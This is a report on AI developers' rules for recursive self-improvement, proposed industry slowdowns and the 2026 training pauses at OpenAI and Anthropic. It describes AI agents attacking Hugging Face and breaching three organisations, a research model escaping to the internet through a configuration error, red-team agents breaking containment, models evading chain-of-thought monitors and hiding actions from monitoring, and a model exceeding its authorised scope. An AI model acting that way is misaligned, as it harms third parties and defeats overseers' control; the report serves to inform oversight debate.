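The speed thresholds only indirectly measure the problem that worries the developers. OpenAI explains its Critical level by the danger that new risks could appear too fast for its "current oversight practices" to identify and reduce them. That danger depends on how much models improve per oversight cycle, which none of the thresholds measures. A company's oversight could keep up even after it passes Anthropic's threshold, or its models could become too hard to check before it reaches any threshold.

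### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but readers could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.2.

A few days before METR published its assessment on 5 November, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its definition. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes the passage from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the definition, judging by both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic gave no new measures and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

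The plans that go with the threshold may not be ready. Anthropic aims to broadly improve its security by July 2027, about eight months after these filings. At twice the old pace, AI would make 16 months' worth of progress in that time.

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level. It called Astra the first model with this rating that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether a model used only by its staff had reached High earlier.

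Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests behind the rating. OpenAI asked the models to:

- find out why real experiments at the company had failed
- write faster low-level code for an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an existing model on a set task with a fixed budget
- build models for machine-learning competitions

On the small-model test, Astra reduced training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, according to *2027* by therandomarchivist. This made training about 1.75 times as fast with Astra and about 1.17 times as fast with Sol.

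None of these tests directly measures how much a model helps the average researcher, which is what the High threshold describes. Zvi thinks they are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its staff's experience of using the model. OpenAI also appears to have no separate tests for the next level, Critical. Its card has sections on evaluating Critical capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, but its section on evaluating self-improvement covers only High.

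OpenAI describes two ways such a model could cause harm. First, it could corrupt research that people later rely on, for instance by altering evaluation results, producing bad training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. OpenAI warns that this may look like ordinary work and do no harm at first. Second, a research agent might obtain credentials or model weights and run without authorisation.

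In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. These measures go beyond the security controls in its 2025 guidelines. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, which makes corrupted research harder to catch.

### Do the thresholds trigger in time?

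The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's lagging indicator triggers. At five times the 2024 pace, that much progress would take a little over seven months. Even if the indicator's "several months" meant only three, that pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress, or about three new model generations at one every four weeks.

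The actual delay would probably be longer, because research is unlikely to become five times as fast overnight. Suppose the pace rises steadily over a year to five times its old level, then stays there.

| When the developer acts | Months since the speed-up began | Pace by then | Progress so far, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current pace reaches 2 times | 3 | 2 times | 4.5 |
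| The past 12 months contain two years of progress | 8.5 | 3.8 times | 20.5 |
| The current pace reaches 5 times | 12 | 5 times | 36 |
| A pace of 5 times has lasted three months | 15 | 5 times | 51 |
| A pace of 5 times has lasted six months | 18 | 5 times | 66 |

In this example, OpenAI's lagging indicator would appear only after more than four years' worth of progress. Anthropic's lower threshold is much better, but only if the company acts when the current pace reaches it. If it waits until a full year has produced two years' worth of progress, research will already be almost four times as fast.

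Measuring the current pace also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If a review of that length began in month three of the example, the pace would rise from 2 to about 2.8 times before the review ended.

When a company must act also depends on whether it has to confirm a doubling or rule one out. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If later estimates were equally uncertain, a company that waited until it was confident of a doubling would act when its central estimate reached about 2.5, while one that acted as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling would do so at about 1.4. OpenAI took this more cautious approach to cybersecurity in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

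A good reason to wait for a sustained speed-up is that some accelerations don't last. One unusually large training run can produce a one-off gain, as Toby Ord thinks happened with Mythos. A company that halted after every good quarter would often halt unnecessarily. Requiring the speed-up to last several months protects OpenAI against false alarms, but at that pace, each extra month spent confirming it allows another five months' worth of progress.

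OpenAI's leading indicator avoids the delay because it depends on what a model can do. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models that it merely expects to reach a Critical level, and starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. This should work better, provided the company can recognise that a model is a superhuman research scientist before putting it to work, but it has published no test for that. A high score on the tests behind Astra's rating wouldn't be enough, because those tests don't measure how well a model chooses research problems.

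The forum post also criticises OpenAI for not defining a "generational improvement", explaining how to compare one release with another, or specifying how many months count as several. OpenAI certifies its own results. For the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the framework's three risk areas that no outside evaluator had assessed.

The post instead proposes a halt once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take people more than two working months, on METR's measure. An independent body would decide when AI had passed that threshold. If Anthropic's trend line holds, AI will reach it in the autumn of 2027. This rule would be clearer than OpenAI's and could trigger a halt before research had sped up very much. But someone would first have to build much longer tests than METR has now.

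A fivefold speed-up that has lasted for months can confirm that OpenAI was right to worry, but it leaves the company too little time to prepare. So OpenAI has to do most of its preparation at the High level, where its specific guidelines require the least.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's rules used to be stricter. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. A 2025 version still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the company had the required safeguards in place.

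From March 2025, that system's lower threshold for AI research was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

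Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole system, both because it had found problems in its thresholds and because of competition. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* cites a Time interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would not be safer if one company paused while the rest of the industry continued.

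The critical blog Tech Trenches accepts this logic but calls it worrying that Anthropic dropped the industry's strictest promise once it became a disadvantage. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The blog does not claim that the valuation caused the change.

Kaplan's argument is strongest for dangers that any leading developer could create. If Anthropic declines to release a model that can help with cyberattacks, a competitor may release a similar one a few months later. The argument is weaker for a misaligned research model inside Anthropic, because a pause would stop that model from corrupting its successor whatever other companies did. The benefit would be temporary if a careless competitor then took the lead, but the pause would still give Anthropic time to find the fault.

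Anthropic had changed its commitments before. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, and the warning signs for that level, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first third-level model without doing all of this. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later noted that it had defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning signs.

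OpenAI has kept its commitment to halt, but it may lower its requirements in a given area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and still protect its models better than the other developer does. These are real restrictions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

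The threshold also conflicts with Anthropic's business plan. Zvi takes the S-1 to mean that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company would slow down just when its investors expect the greatest rewards.

### A safety case at each stage

A developer that must justify each step before taking it doesn't have to measure how fast it is progressing. It can justify a step with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

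OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of these environments so that staff can find weaknesses first. During internal deployment, OpenAI monitors all uses that involve tools.

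This approach directly limits the gain per oversight cycle. If AI made training five times as fast but a review still took a month, the finished model would have to wait for the review. Unlike thresholds, the reviews use resources even when nothing is wrong, because OpenAI still has to carry them out. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring alone requires about 20% extra computing power.

A developer could pass every review and still make a very large leap in capability between two of them, unless it limited how much stronger each new model could be. The reviewers' independence is another weakness, because the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, which may examine OpenAI's decisions, are both part of OpenAI. A research model can also influence its successor during the first stage, before anyone has approved the research model for wider use.

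OpenAI has asked for rules that would apply to its competitors too. On 9 September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for clear criteria for when developers should slow or stop work on new models, according to the news site Arab48. It also proposed international technical standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), these would include common measures of progress towards RSI, rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, and procedures for reporting incidents.

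Common measures would address one of the main faults in the present thresholds, which is that each company chooses its own baseline and does its own calculation. But OpenAI stressed that the international framework was not meant for licensing models or checking them before release. Each government would decide whether to make the standards law.

By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI wants to judge when a model has reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. It has published how its own models' scores have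 changed over time. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it doesn't directly measure how much a model can speed up research. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

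## Will the developers slow down, and what happened when they did?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training, and Anthropic paused part of its own. Neither company did so because AI research had accelerated past a threshold set in its rules. During the same months, leaders of both companies called for the whole industry to slow down. Much of what they proposed depends on competitors or governments, and they have promised to do much less on their own.

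### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was an expectation rather than a promise, and it depended on systems for checking compliance that did not yet exist. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

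A single company could stop immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would accomplish much less. It would change who is in the lead without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. If the least cautious developers used the time to catch up, everyone could end up less safe.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' choice to the prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. An agreement can solve the problem only if the companies would notice cheating.

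Anthropic expects cheating to be harder to notice than in earlier arms control. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips have many ordinary uses. A company that secretly continued development could also take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

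Some pauses don't involve this dilemma. A company whose agents have just broken into other businesses has good reason to stop them even if no competitor pauses. OpenAI was in that position in July.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories by the next day.

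Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text of the letter. The signatories warned that AI could speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools". They did not ask anyone to change pace yet.

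Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI was careful about timing, saying that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". By one count on the day of publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

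Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was decent but understated the danger. The signatories wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, and he doubted that either would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, a slowdown would have to last until researchers had solved a much harder problem than improving security.

### Pachocki and Amodei call for a slower pace

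By September, the companies' leaders were asking for more than preparation. In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

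He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The company's own post that day promised to slow or stop work on systems that OpenAI found it could not sufficiently safeguard. Both promises leave OpenAI to decide when this is necessary.

Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, six days later. He wanted a slower pace for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

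Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023, because he didn't see what researchers would have done with the extra time. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the faults that researchers need to study. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

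Under his plan, developers would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the limits on progress depend on other companies, and the international agreements depend on governments.

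Anthropic's unilateral commitment therefore doesn't itself slow development. It could still make a later slowdown possible, because evaluators inside a company can see whether it keeps its promises. They would report incidents and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

### How the other companies responded

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers first, because competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to limit their progress. Altman welcomed federal rules, but according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he saw no need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption before starting.

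Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward", as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. In July he had proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. That proposal also depends on other companies taking part.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with all three, wrote "Dario is right". But he also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that only withheld capabilities from the public could keep using its new models to build better ones.

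ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company can deal with its own problems as they arise.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors could help verify a slowdown, but the companies would still have to agree on one.

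| Developer | What it says it will do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators; wait 14 days before a new frontier model works on capabilities | A verified slowdown or pause, and limits on the rate of progress |
| OpenAI | Slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard; admit embedded evaluators | Shared safety standards that every developer must meet before scaling further |
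| Google DeepMind | Stop if safeguards for the next stage are not ready, on Albanie's account | A slowdown coordinated by a standards body |

### The pauses of 2026

By the time Amodei's essay appeared, both OpenAI and Anthropic had already interrupted some of their work.

| When | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
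| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities |
| Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments | Its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model got limited access to the internet |
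| Reported on 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. RL is risky when the model has strong hacking skills, because the model often has to run code or use other tools. On 20 July, after discovering the attack, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and soon restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI then examined each type of work separately before letting that work continue.

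OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some research still continued under stronger controls during the pause, and the company trained and tested smaller systems before starting its largest run.

OpenAI has also made short pauses part of its routine. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This can limit the damage from a single run without stopping the whole research programme, provided the monitors detect the problem.

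Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A month earlier it had disclosed the break-ins, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.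 It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI announced this three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, a day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Embedded evaluators could check such repairs before a company resumes training, if it gave them the access and time.

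The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), is different because it concerned a release. OpenAI kept a model with a known fault from the public but continued work on the next one. About seven weeks later, it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line.

### Why they stopped

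The two companies stopped because their security had failed, their models had overstepped their instructions, or their models might have dangerous hacking abilities. Neither was responding to a measurement showing that research had become too fast to oversee.

The speed of research was a background factor. In August, OpenAI said that rapid progress in its internal research had made its work on safeguards more urgent. Amodei gave acceleration as the first of his two reasons for slowing down. But when Anthropic later told investors that it had met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, it announced no new measures.

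Developers can act on a breach more easily than on the acceleration of AI research. A breach happens on a particular day and has victims, and engineers can list the repairs needed. METR could measure the speed-up at Anthropic only roughly, and no repair would end it. A company that paused because of acceleration would have to decide how much understanding or oversight was enough to start again.

The September pause ended once OpenAI had strengthened its containment, monitoring and shutdown systems. That was a reasonable condition after a containment failure, but it didn't ensure that safety researchers had time to catch up with the models. The two-week pause and the 11-day pause total 25 days, about as long as the best models take to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace. A three-month oversight cycle is more than three times as long as the two pauses combined.

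Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research comes closer to addressing the pace, because it applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. But Anthropic can keep using older models for that research in the meantime.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI has published data that show how easily research can shift to other models when work with one is restricted. On 7 August, it began requiring stricter security for work with Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

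Those three figures also imply that, before the change, Astra-class models used about 25 of every 100 chips in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, and other models used about 75. Astra-class models then lost about 15 of those chips and the other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about two.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI thinks the data are consistent with some training and experiments moving to other models, and says this matches what its researchers reported.

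By contrast, when OpenAI shut down its training service in the earlier restriction on 20 July, the computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment. Researchers could not get around that restriction by switching to another model, because it covered a shared service. The August restriction applied to one class of model, and researchers could use their chips for something else.

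The data come from a single week at one company and cover only some RL workloads. They also don't show how much ordinary training Astra lost, because most of the computing power Astra had used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI has not said how useful the experiments on other models were.

Still, slowing one model doesn't necessarily slow research. If the danger is that Astra might break into other companies' systems, restricting Astra addresses it directly, even if other models get the spare chips. If the danger is that research is advancing faster than people can oversee it, those chips matter a great deal, because researchers could use them to find better training methods on weaker models and apply the methods to Astra later. Research would probably still slow somewhat, since some methods help mainly in large models.

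Substitution also complicates the verified agreement that Anthropic wants. Inspectors who checked only Astra would have seen a fall of nearly 60%, even though total RL computing power had barely changed. They would need to track computing power across the whole company, including smaller experiments, and know how it was being used.

OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with computing power that new controls affect. Companies could reserve it for safety research. If the 13 chips in the example had all gone to alignment work, restricting Astra would have both slowed capability research and increased preparation. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure environments, but it hasn't said how much of the extra computing power for other models went to that work.

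### The case against slowing down

The main argument against a developer slowing down alone is that competitors will catch up, and this argument is stronger for longer slowdowns. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival would lose less than a tenth of its lead if it stopped completely for 11 days, but would fall two months behind if it stopped for six months. Companies can therefore pause briefly to fix their security without any agreement and keep most of their lead, but a leader that slowed down for the year or two that Amodei wants would probably lose its position unless others slowed too.

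Whether losing the lead is bad for safety depends on who takes it. If the next company is just as careful, the pause gains time for the industry, though the company that paused loses its lead. But the pause may also give a reckless competitor control of the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's argument depends on this being a serious risk, but a company has a financial interest in believing that its competitors are less careful.

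A coordinated slowdown has the opposite problem, because it could preserve the leaders' advantage. Amodei presents it partly as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead", which gives companies that are behind less reason to welcome it. The Indian Express reports that the technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, and that other critics feared regulation would crush competition. The American lead would also shrink if only democratic countries slowed down, so Amodei's claim holds only if that lead is already large or if rivals such as China agree to slow down too.

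Pachocki makes the other main argument, that defending against dangerous AI requires strong models. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Later, people may need powerful AI to stop rogue agents in real time or protect against engineered diseases. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the defenders might have weaker models than the attackers.

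This argument supports using strong models for defence more clearly than it supports training stronger ones as fast as possible. Even while OpenAI had paused training in September, its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool in widely used web software. Corrected versions are now available. A better model may also help defenders less if their main difficulty is repairing flaws rather than finding them, as it was after Mythos found thousands.

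A defensive model must also be trustworthy, because it needs access to the systems it protects. If developers train models faster than they can check them, they may give that access to a model that misuses it. Pachocki himself asks for "powerful, aligned AI" and warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.
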